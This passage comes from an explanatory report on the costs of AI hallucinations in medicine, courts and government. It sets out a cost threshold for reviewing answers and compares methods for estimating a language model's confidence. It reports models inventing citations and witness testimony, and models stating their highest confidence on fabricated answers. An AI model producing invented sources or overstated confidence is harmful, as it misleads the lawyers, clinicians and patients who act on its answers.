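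Later work has not filled the gap. Heydari and Alavi searched for studies of medical hallucination published up to July 2026 and found 21 that met their criteria. Sixteen were reviews or opinion pieces. The other five, which include the study by Kim and colleagues, tested models or ways of improving them, and none recorded what happened to patients. In one, eight AI systems worked through four clinical pharmacy problems, and three-quarters of them overlooked reasons a patient should not take a drug. A pharmacist who followed that advice could harm a patient, but the study did not measure how often that would happen.

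Hallucinations in medicine may still do harm that goes unnoticed. A doctor who acts on a false recommendation may never learn that it was false, and a patient who gets worse was often already ill. A hospital therefore has to estimate how serious an error would be from its own knowledge of what its staff would do with one.

### Harm in courts and government

Law has better records, because a judge who finds an invented citation usually writes about it. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It had 2,334 cases on 23 November, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth, which had over a month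 left. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, though the recent figures may rise as more decisions come to light.

These counts cover court decisions, so they omit false citations that nobody noticed, and they include many cases in which nobody was punished. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, reviewed the 1,492 American entries in October. It found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers, and that 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. British figures need even more care because Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes suspected and disputed cases among the 100 entries and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI.

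Some of the harm is well documented. In September, New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 over a brief in a murder appeal. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT to summarise the trial, and the brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). His client is serving a life sentence, and a public defender has since taken over the appeal. In New York, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In November, the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over an error-filled submission (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

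Invented citations also burden judges, who complained in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) that checking such citations distracts them from the merits of their cases. Charlotin, who has read more of these decisions than almost anyone, still told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may well be right, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 2,334 cases.

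Governments have had similar trouble. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or quasi-official documents. In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed in 2025 to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a government report on welfare compliance. The report had cited academic works that did not exist and quoted words that a judge had never written. The department said the corrected version made the same recommendations, so the known harm is the money and the lost trust, and nobody has shown that the errors hurt a welfare claimant.

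### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that a system has produced an answer with probability *p* of being correct, and that a wrong answer costs *C* if somebody acts on it. Giving the answer without a review then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. A review costs *c* whether the answer turns out to be right or wrong. If the reviewer catches every error, there is nothing more to pay. So it is cheaper to skip the review when

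(1 − *p*)*C* < *c*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *c*/*C*.

The confidence threshold for answering without review depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a review. The value of a correct answer doesn't affect it, because the user gets one either way. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 90%. At a hundred times it is 99%, and at ten thousand times it is 99.99%. If a review costs more than the error it might prevent, the threshold falls below zero and reviewing is never worthwhile.

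Benchmark penalties work the same way. The harshest penalty Kalai and colleagues tried, 9 points, corresponds to an error only ten times as bad as a review. Many hospital mistakes are far more than ten times as bad as losing a few minutes of a doctor's time.

The cost of a review includes any delay, which can be the largest part in an emergency. If no reviewer is available and the system must abstain, *c* is the cost of leaving the question unanswered. *C* is an average over the ways an answer could be wrong. A drug dose that is ten times too high is much worse than one that is 5% too high, so a system that handles both dosing questions and appointment times needs a different threshold for each.

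The rule also depends on calibration. Suppose an error costs a hundred times as much as a review, and the system releases answers at a stated confidence of 99%. If only 95% of those answers are correct, the expected cost of releasing one is five times the cost of reviewing it. If reviewers miss some errors, however, the case for review is weaker.

### When an estimate pays for itself

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer 10,000 tax questions, and the model gets 200 wrong. Having a person review an answer costs $5. A confidence estimate flags 2,000 answers as doubtful, including 160 of the 200 wrong ones. Suppose also that reviewers catch every error in the answers they review.

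If a wrong answer costs $500, perhaps because the customer has to pay a fine, then releasing everything without review means the 200 errors cost $100,000. Reviewing everything costs $50,000. Reviewing only the flagged answers is cheapest at $30,000, which is $10,000 for the review plus $20,000 for the 40 errors that the estimate missed.

If a wrong answer costs only $50, releasing everything costs $10,000. Reviewing the flagged answers also costs $10,000, and the missed errors add $2,000. The company therefore loses $2,000 by acting on the estimate, even though the estimate works as well as before.

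| Cost of one error | Release everything | Review everything | Review flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $12,000 |
| $250 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| $500 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| $2,000 | $400,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |

These results agree with the threshold. The flagged answers are correct 92% of the time and the others 99.5% of the time. At $500 per error the threshold is 99%, so the company should review only the flagged answers. At $50 the threshold is 90%, so it should release both groups without review. At $2,000 the threshold is 99.75%, so it should review both.

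In this example the estimate saves money only if an error costs between $62.50 and $1,000. It saves the most at $250, where releasing everything and reviewing everything would cost the same. These figures leave out the cost of producing the estimate, which can be substantial if the model has to answer each question several times. At $500 per error, the estimate saves $20,000 compared with full review, so it is worth having if it costs less than $2 per question.

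The upper limit complicates DNV's argument that confidence estimates matter most where errors do the most harm. Above $1,000 per error, the company should read every answer, and it is worse off if the estimate leads it to skip 8,000 of them. A better estimate would raise the limit. To be worth using at $2,000 per error, the estimate would have to leave fewer than 20 errors among the 8,000 unflagged answers instead of 40. At $10,000, it would have to leave fewer than four, an error rate below 1 in 2,000. The company would need nearly 6,000 unflagged test answers with no errors to show that with 95% confidence, by the calculation for error-free testing.

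The lower limit is less firm, because the company doesn't have to review every answer the estimate flags. Suppose the 500 most doubtful answers contain 100 of the errors. Reviewing only those answers would cost $2,500, and the other 100 errors would cost $5,000 at $50 each. The total of $7,500 is less than the $10,000 cost of releasing everything without review. A confidence estimate that ranks answers finely is therefore more useful than one that only sorts them into two groups.

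Most of the saving comes from discrimination. If the company had picked 2,000 answers to review at random, it would have expected to find only 40 of the 200 errors. At $500 per error, random review would have cost $90,000, hardly better than reviewing nothing.

### Whose costs count

Applying the formula to real work means deciding whose losses to count, and people who would save money by skipping a review have a reason to count only their own. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and can check a citation in five minutes, each check costs $25. One judge quoted by Bloomberg Government put the usual sanction for false citations at $1,500 to $5,000. At $5,000, the threshold is 99.5%. But a lawyer who expects the court to catch only one invented citation in ten would put the average cost of each at $500 and the threshold at 95%.

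That calculation leaves out the harm to other people. The lawyer in New Mexico paid $5,000, but the person with the most to lose was a man appealing against a life sentence. The threshold should also reflect the harm to clients, opponents and the court, which would raise it far above 99.5%. The law may eventually make those who take the decisions liable for more of the harm. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes four recent cases in which courts in China, Germany and the United States considered whether AI providers are liable for hallucinations.

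Choosing a confidence threshold sets a price on wrong answers, even in medicine, where some people understandably object in principle to putting a price on a patient's injury. A hospital that pays $50 for each review and releases answers without review at 99% confidence or above is acting as if a wrong answer cost $5,000. If its doctors think that figure is far too low, the threshold is too low as well.

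### Answers that something else can check

A confidence estimate is unnecessary when a check is almost free. In the threshold formula, *c*/*C* is then close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%, so it makes sense to check every answer, however confident the model is.

Mathematical proof is the clearest case of a use that doesn't need a confidence estimate, because a program can check the model's work. Lean is a programming language in which people or language models can write proofs in full detail. A small program at its core checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the rules. A model could produce a thousand bad proofs and one good one, and a mathematician would only need to look at the one Lean accepted, however confident the model was in it.

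Somebody still has to make sure that Lean has checked the right statement, which can be hard. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are non-negative whole numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement that accidentally relies on these conventions may be true for an uninteresting reason. Proofs about software raise the same difficulty. If an engineer asks for a sorting program and requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and Lean will accept the proof. The engineer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

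Software tests take less work to write than formal statements, but they cover less. A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year will pass tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but get 2100 wrong. A model that writes both the program and its tests may make the same mistake in each. Tests can replace a confidence estimate when they cover the cases that matter and someone other than the model has decided what counts as correct. That is often easy to arrange for a spreadsheet macro, but writing adequate tests for a chemical plant's control software may take most of the effort.

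Outside mathematics and programming, the usual check is to open the source the model cites. Checking whether a court case exists takes a minute or two, and software can do much of the work. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker that detects hallucinated citations. If lawyers had at least checked that their citations existed, many of the 2,334 cases would not be in the database.

A real source may not support the claim, though, so the user also has to read it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Today's tools may do better, but users still need to read the document. Checking citations also can't reveal what an answer left out. GPT-4o's summary of the hospital case did not mention the gastric bypass,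 so a reader had no statement about it to check.

Checking a model's output defeats the purpose of using it when the check takes as long as doing the work. The New Mexico lawyer could have searched the trial transcript for the witnesses' names and discovered that the witnesses were invented. But confirming that a summary of a trial is complete and fair requires reading the whole transcript, which the lawyer used ChatGPT to avoid. A confidence estimate would be most valuable for work like this, which has no quick external check.

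### Uses where people review everything anyway

In the tax example, a company that reads every answer before releasing it does not need a confidence estimate. Some institutions already work this way. A newspaper editor reads every article before publication, and a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for everything in it. Requiring a clinician to approve every change to a penicillin allergy record is also full review.

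Full review costs *c* for every answer, so its total cost grows with the number of questions while an error that costs more doesn't make it any dearer. That makes it attractive for a small number of very important decisions. It is much less practical for a hospital system that produces an alert every few seconds, where there may not be enough qualified people to read everything at any price. (People also get tired, and how well they review in practice is a separate problem.)

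Reviewing every answer can still work as a safeguard when it no longer saves money. Suppose an employee could have answered each tax question from scratch for $5. A company that spends $5 reviewing each of the model's answers then saves nothing by using the model. At $500 per error, reviewing only the flagged answers costs $30,000 instead of $50,000, so in this case the confidence estimate makes the model worth using. But this is a different claim from DNV's, because the company could have been just as safe without the estimate, by reviewing everything or not using the model. It needs the estimate to be safe and save money at the same time.

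That probably describes a large share of the cases in which organisations want confidence estimates. A model that drafts letters for a doctor to read is useful if reading a letter is much quicker than writing one. But if a model reads 500 pages of medical records and reports that they contain nothing important, the doctor can only confirm this by reading all 500 pages.

Human review can also fail as a substitute for a confidence estimate when the answer has effects before anyone reads it. An AI agent that sends emails or changes files may take a hundred actions between human checks. Hu and colleagues point out that an early mistake can affect all the later steps, so one wrong decision may do much more harm than that step alone suggests. The organisation could require approval for each step, but it would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

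### Systems that make fewer errors than people

The most serious objection to DNV's conclusion is that a system without a confidence estimate can still be an improvement. Suppose the tax company's employees get 3% of questions wrong by hand, and the model gets 2% wrong. At $500 per error, the employees' mistakes cost $150,000 per 10,000 questions and the model's cost $100,000. A rule that kept the model out of use until it had a trustworthy confidence estimate would cause 100 extra wrong answers for every 10,000 questions. If the questions were about chest pain instead of tax, those extra errors could kill people.

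People are also often bad at estimating probabilities. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rodman and colleagues in which GPT-4 sometimes estimated the likelihood of a disease better than clinicians did, although both were far from the true rates. It would be odd to require calibrated confidence from a model but never ask for it from the doctor it might replace.

A fair comparison, however, has to include the cost of errors as well as their number. If the model's mistakes were more bizarre than the employees' and cost an average of $800 each, 200 of them would cost $160,000, more than the 300 human ones. The model must also face the same questions as the employees, including the unclear and badly written ones. The human error rate should be the rate for the whole office, because an employee who is unsure can ask a colleague or look something up. An experiment in which people answer alone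 and against the clock will make the model look better than it is.

Errors may also be more concentrated in a model than in a group of people. One doctor's misunderstanding affects that doctor's patients, but a misunderstanding in a model used by hundreds of hospitals can affect patients in all of them, and colleagues who consult the same model won't notice it. Two systems with the same average error rate can therefore carry very different risks of a large accident.

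Without a chatbot, people who represent themselves in court would often have no help at all. Lee puts 64% of the UK entries in this category, which also includes lawyers acting for themselves and companies without a lawyer. A chatbot that invents one in twenty of the cases it cites might still leave some of these people better off, or it might ruin an otherwise decent claim. We can't tell which from the databases, because they contain only the filings that went wrong.

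If a system clearly outperforms people, that is a reason to allow it without a confidence estimate, but its users should still make any easy check that would improve it further. The New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which a lawyer's papers contained 23 fake citations. The lawyer told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate, but the court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake ones, which anyone could have found by looking them up.

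## Getting a confidence estimate from a language model

The tax company's confidence estimate flagged 160 of its model's 200 errors. Language models don't normally give a confidence estimate with their answers, so someone has to produce one. The methods a company can use depend largely on how much of the model its supplier lets it see.

### The wording of the answer

Without a numerical estimate, users can judge a model's confidence only from its wording. People often say "I think" or "it might be" when they are unsure, and language models produce the same phrases. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested in *Wrong with Confidence* whether these phrases indicate that an answer is likely to be wrong. They publicly registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers, which made it harder to fit the hypotheses to the results.

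One study tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete version and a version with a key detail removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for it about a third of the time and otherwise guessed.

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a hedge is some evidence of an error. But 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and a user who checked only the hedged answers would have missed them. Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, where chance is 0.5. Details missing from some questions don't explain this, because on the complete questions the models hedged only 22.3% of their wrong answers and 8.2% of their right ones.

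The 75.3% counted as unhedged includes plain statements and some answers containing words such as "likely". Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words like "definitely", but users will usually take a plain statement as fact. The two raters agreed only moderately about hedging until they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, and the study included no closed commercial models.

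### Probabilities of the output tokens

The numerical estimate that takes the least extra computation uses probabilities the model has already computed, one for each token in its answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer.

Reading a model's confidence from its token probabilities is most useful when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 30% and the other three options a combined 10%. The remaining 60% goes to tokens that aren't options, such as "The". Dividing 30% by the options' total of 40% gives A a confidence of 75%.

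Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found that this correction raised the AUROC of one small Gemma model from 0.457 to 0.788 on a set of yes-or-no questions. It made almost no difference to a GLM model, which already scored 0.833 without it.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 90%, an answer of ten tokens has a probability of 35% and an answer of thirty tokens only 4%, although the longer answer may be just as likely to be true. Developers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

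A second difficulty, which averaging doesn't help with, is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model might divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so each looks doubtful. As *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) puts it, token probabilities mix up variation in language with uncertainty about meaning.

Another approach looks at how the model spread its probability over all the possible next tokens. The usual measure of this spread is entropy, written

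H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the possible tokens and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when every token is equally likely. The software calculates it at each step and then takes an average, or the highest value, over the answer.

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) tested token entropy on four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half of their 200 questions had true answers, and the other half had none because they were about things such as invented people, imaginary treaties or future events. Entropy separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.757, and exporting it added only about 2.4% to the computation. On five other models, some of them much larger, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

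One caption in the paper describes high entropy on fabricated answers, while another reports that they had lower entropy than true ones, so anyone using the method should check which holds for their own questions. The method is particularly weak on invented references. Mason and Anand found that these had lower entropy than real ones, perhaps because a model can write something like "Smith et al., 2024" fluently without retrieving any details. A law firm that relied on token entropy would therefore tend to trust invented citations, which can get lawyers fined, more than real ones.

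A more basic obstacle is that many suppliers do not release token probabilities. According to Mason and Anand, early commercial interfaces provided them, but today's leading models typically return only text. Sadi and colleagues had the same problem with open-weight models, because the cloud service they used returned an empty probability field on every call.

### Confidence stated on request

The simplest way to prompt a language model for a confidence estimate is to ask for an answer and the probability that it is correct. This needs no special access and uses only a few extra tokens.

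The prompt can also ask for more than one candidate answer. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes one prompt that asks for two answers with a probability for each, and another that asks for probabilities for all the candidates, adding up to 100%. A single confidence number may not take into account the alternatives to the model's first answer. When the probabilities must add up to 100%, any probability given to an alternative leaves less for the first answer.

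Researchers disagree about how well it works to ask a model to state its confidence. The best-known favourable result is from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Llama 2 model. It found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, a standard measure of calibration error was 0.078 using the model's probabilities and 0.024 using stated confidence. Asking for several guesses often reduced the error further. On science questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.256 using the model's probabilities, 0.234 with one stated guess and 0.065 with four. Asking the model to reason before answering did not help.

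Mason and Anand asked their four main models how confident they were in each answer and found that stated confidence was highest on fabrications. As a way to detect fabrications, stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance, so a user would have done better to trust the answers with the lowest stated confidence.

The studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues mostly asked ordinary trivia and science questions and measured calibration. The suppliers of most of these models did not reveal token probabilities, so the "model probabilities" came from asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than this count.

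Stated confidence was hardly better than the count at discrimination, the property that provided most of the saving in the tax example. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model's answers remained as it abstained on the questions it was least confident about. On this measure, ChatGPT's stated confidence scored 0.879 on trivia, against 0.869 for the count, and 0.744 on science, against 0.752 for the count.

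Half of Mason and Anand's questions, by contrast, had no true answer, and they describe their scores as separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which is different from separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model correctly replies that a treaty never existed and says it is 95% confident, its high confidence counts against it.

Such replies may have been common. The models handled about 606 of the 800 responses (75.8%) correctly. At most 400 of these can have been correct answers to answerable questions, so the models must have correctly abstained in at least 206 of the 400 responses to unanswerable questions. If the researchers scored stated confidence as the paper describes, the low scores could partly reflect confident, proper refusals. The claim that confidence peaks on fabrications would then be stronger than the scores can support.

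The models differed as well. Tian and colleagues mostly used the leading commercial chatbots of 2023, while Mason and Anand measured stated confidence in small models. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 ways of estimating uncertainty and found that stated confidence worked about 10% better in the larger models of two families, though even these had only 3 or 4 billion parameters.

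In both studies, stated confidence was unreliable on questions that invite false answers. Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions. ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.389 when it stated a single guess, nearly six times its error on trivia.

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open-weight models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On tasks with a fixed list of answers, they compared each rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The low correlation doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong, because token probabilities can be wrong too. But many models gave nearly every answer an 8 or a 10, so their ratings can't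 do much to separate good answers from bad ones.

Models trained to follow instructions also gave worse-calibrated ratings than the base models, with an average error of 0.287 against 0.191. Adding criticism or approval to the prompt raised the ratings without bringing them closer to the models' probabilities.

A company that can see only a model's written output could reasonably ask the model to state its confidence on ordinary factual questions, provided the company first tests those confidence numbers on its own questions. It shouldn't rely on them to identify questions that have no answer.

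### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Instead of asking for a number, the software can ask a yes-or-no question and read the confidence from the token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a version of this method in 2022. In the version used by Xie and colleagues, the model first answers the user's question as usual. The software then adds "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No." and looks at the probabilities for the next token. The confidence is

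P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 60% and "No" has 15%, the confidence is 60/75, or 80%. This takes little extra computation because the model generates only one more token, but the supplier must reveal the token probabilities. Without them, the software can ask the same yes-or-no question many times and count the answers, which is slower and less precise.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. On trivia questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.748 to 0.859, far better than the 0.56 for hedging found by Sadi and colleagues, who used different models and questions. Calibration was poor, with errors of 0.181 to 0.411 on the same questions. Most estimates were close to 0% or 100%. The method can therefore rank answers fairly well, but its output is not reliable as a probability.

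It is a little surprising that the method works at all, since the same model produces both the answer and the verdict. It may work because recognising a correct answer can be easier than producing one. A person who can't recall a novelist's name may still recognise it on a list.

### Agreement between repeated answers

If a model has no information about a woman's birthday, it may give a different date each time somebody asks. The software can therefore estimate the model's confidence by asking the same question several times and measuring how well the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues tested the simplest version, which compares two answers.

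Comparing the exact text of answers would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) solve this with a three-step method that compares meanings.

1. The software asks the model the same question ten times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to vary. It also takes one answer at a low temperature, which is the one the user would see.
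2. It sorts the ten answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model judges whether one answer implies another.
3. It works out the share of the probability that belongs to each group and calculates the entropy of these shares.

The formula is the same as for tokens, but it now applies to meanings:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

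P(C) is the probability assigned to group C. The full version adds up the probabilities of the answers in the group, then rescales so that all the groups add up to 1. A simpler version uses the fraction of answers that fall in the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that the simpler version worked about as well, and it requires no token probabilities.

They report that a model, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes correctly named a mutant protein called KRAS G12C and sometimes named the similar-sounding KRAS G12D. Suppose that seven out of ten answers name G12C, two name G12D and one names some other protein.

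| Group | Share of answers, p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| KRAS G12D | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Another protein | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten answers had named G12C, they would form one group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy would be zero because ln 1 is zero, however the model had phrased them. If each answer had named a different protein, the semantic entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers.

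Semantic entropy describes the question more than any particular answer, and it is not a probability. Ten answers that split five to five have an entropy of 0.69, lower than the 0.80 in the example, even though each answer has only half the votes and the most common answer in the example has seven-tenths. The entropy in the example is also 0.80 whether the user sees the majority answer or a less common one. To turn entropy into a confidence estimate, a developer needs to use questions with known answers to measure how often the model is right at each level of entropy.

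Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering subjects such as trivia, biology and simple mathematics. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording instead of meaning and 0.698 for a version of the true-or-false method. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and an early Mistral, which newer models have long since surpassed. The true-or-false method seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller today.

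Measuring confidence in a long answer takes extra steps because the answer contains many claims. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers used software to split the text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the software calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but the test covered only 150 claims about 21 people.

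The grouping step can also go wrong. When the researchers asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The software put these in separate groups, so the model looked uncertain even though its answers were compatible. Whether the difference matters depends on the use, since a lawyer checking a deadline would need the exact day but a historian might not.

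*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that estimating confidence by comparing answers usually takes about ten full answers, and that the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of answers. Farquhar and colleagues save some work by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group. If all ten answers agree, this takes nine comparisons, or 18 checks because each comparison runs in both directions. If they all differ, it can take 90 checks. The extra computation may be trivial for a short factual question, but for a 20-page report the model has to write the report ten more times.

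Other methods score how similar the sampled answers are without sorting them into groups. Two of these, Deg and EigV, ranked first overall on short answers in the comparison by Ou and colleagues, but the margins could be small. On trivia questions put to a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, Deg, EigV and semantic entropy all had an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.68 for multiplying the token probabilities. On school mathematics problems, which the model had to answer without writing out any working, all three scored about 0.46, no better than chance. So a developer with access to token probabilities should check whether sampling ten extra answers improves the estimate enough to justify the added computation.

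Agreement also isn't truth, since a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it ten times out of ten.

### Classifiers that learn from past answers

A developer who knows which of a model's past answers were wrong can train a second, much smaller program, called a classifier, to predict errors from information about each answer.

One way to estimate confidence is to train a classifier on the model's internal activations. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and the final layer's list determines the token probabilities. The developer runs the model on questions with known answers, saves one of these lists for each question, and marks each answer as right or wrong. The classifier learns which patterns tend to accompany errors. It can then score a new answer almost instantly, but only someone with access to the model's activations can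 use it.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to estimate confidence from a model's activations. The model computes its token probabilities from its activations, and the meaning of an answer depends on the tokens, so each stage can lose information from the one before. In one example, a very small model repeatedly reached the same wrong result on a mathematics question, while its activations resembled those that go with uncertainty.

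More information doesn't guarantee a better estimate, because the classifier has to learn how to use it. In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, a simple classifier trained on activations had an average AUROC of 0.687, well below the 0.790 for semantic entropy. It did even worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Researchers have also trained classifiers to predict semantic entropy from a single run of the model, which avoids generating ten answers each time.

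A classifier can also work without access to the model's internals. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, observe that any sensible company will collect and mark answers before deployment, if only to test its system. They split these marked answers into a training set and a reference set. For each new question, the software finds the most similar questions in the reference set and looks up whether the model answered them correctly. The classifier combines this record with any other available scores, such as stated confidence or semantic entropy, and outputs a probability that the new answer is correct.

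Suppose a hospital's model answered 20 questions about children's doses and got nine wrong. That record is a good reason to doubt its next answer about a child's dose, even if the model states 95% confidence and gives the same answer ten times. Methods that look at each question in isolation don't take this record into account.

Mbacke and colleagues report that their classifiers consistently beat the original scores, although the best type of classifier varied by task. Semantic entropy is not a probability, but the classifier learns to convert it into one. Running the classifier takes little compute compared with generating an answer. Marking takes the most effort, since a person would need about 167 hours to mark 2,000 answers at five minutes each. The company also needs to keep some marked answers out of both sets to test the result.

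### Training for accurate confidence

Developers can also train the language model itself to give better confidence estimates, but the obvious way to reward it has the wrong effect.

Suppose 70% of a model's answers to one kind of question are correct, and nothing distinguishes the right ones from the wrong ones. The developer asks the model whether each answer is correct and gives it one point for every accurate "Yes" or "No". If the model outputs "Yes" 70% of the time, it earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58 points on average. If it always outputs "Yes", it earns 0.70. Training on this score therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 100%, although the accurate figure is 70%.

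The developer can avoid this by scoring the stated probability instead of the verdict. One way is to count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then deduct the square of the difference between that value and the stated probability. A model that is right 70% of the time would lose 0.30 points on average by stating 100%, and 0.21 by stating 70%. Stating 70% gives the smallest average deduction, so the model does best by giving the accurate figure.

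Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to reproduce example outputs, creates a similar incentive. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct output. If the correct verdict is "Yes" in 70% of the examples, the average penalty is also lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70%.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way, on seven kinds of task and on questions about whether its own answers were correct. The average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, and calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034.

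The training also made the model's confidence estimates more useful in a system that consulted documents whenever confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Before the training, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% only increased the share of questions that triggered a search from 25% to 31%, because most estimates were near 0% or 100%. After the training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so the developer could choose how cautious the system should be.

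The researchers had to choose the training examples carefully. Training the model on the original worked solutions from a set of school mathematics problems lowered its accuracy on such problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training it on correct solutions it had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6%. They tested the model on the same seven kinds of task they had used in training, so a hospital could not assume that the improvement would carry over to its own questions.

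Xie and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, makes confidence less reliable. Their reasoning is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show this. Further reinforcement learning left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.809, and slightly reduced the calibration error, to 0.135. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, which may have made its confidence less reliable before the experiment began. Tian and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They found that the token probabilities of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters were generally worse calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback than before.

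### What each level of access allows

A hospital that uses a commercial model through an ordinary interface can ask for a stated confidence, compare repeated answers or train a classifier on answers it has marked right or wrong. It can't read the model's activations and often can't see token probabilities. The supplier could use these to produce a confidence estimate and sell it with the answers, but the hospital would still have to test the estimate. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use every method.

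A developer with full access could also train several versions of a model and compare their answers, but Ou and colleagues rank this among the methods that require the most compute.

In the table, each level of access also allows the methods listed above it. Every method needs questions with known answers for testing. The last column shows which methods also need such questions to produce an estimate.

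| Access needed | Method | Extra work for each answer | Known answers needed to build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Hedges in the wording | None | No |
| Interface only | Confidence stated on request | A few tokens | No |
| Interface only | Semantic entropy by counting | About ten more answers, plus comparisons | Only to turn it into a probability |
| Interface only | Classifier using past answers | A search for similar questions, plus any other scores it uses | Yes |
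| Token probabilities | Probability of the answer, or token entropy | Almost none | Only to turn entropy into a probability |
| Token probabilities | Probability of "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct | One token | No |
| Token probabilities | Semantic entropy, full version | About ten more answers, plus comparisons | Only to turn it into a probability |
| Full model | Classifier using internal activations | Almost none | Yes |
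| Full model | Fine-tuning for accurate confidence | One token, after the initial training | Yes |
| Full model | Several trained versions of the model | One answer from each version | Yes, for training |

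## Testing whether the confidence estimate can be trusted

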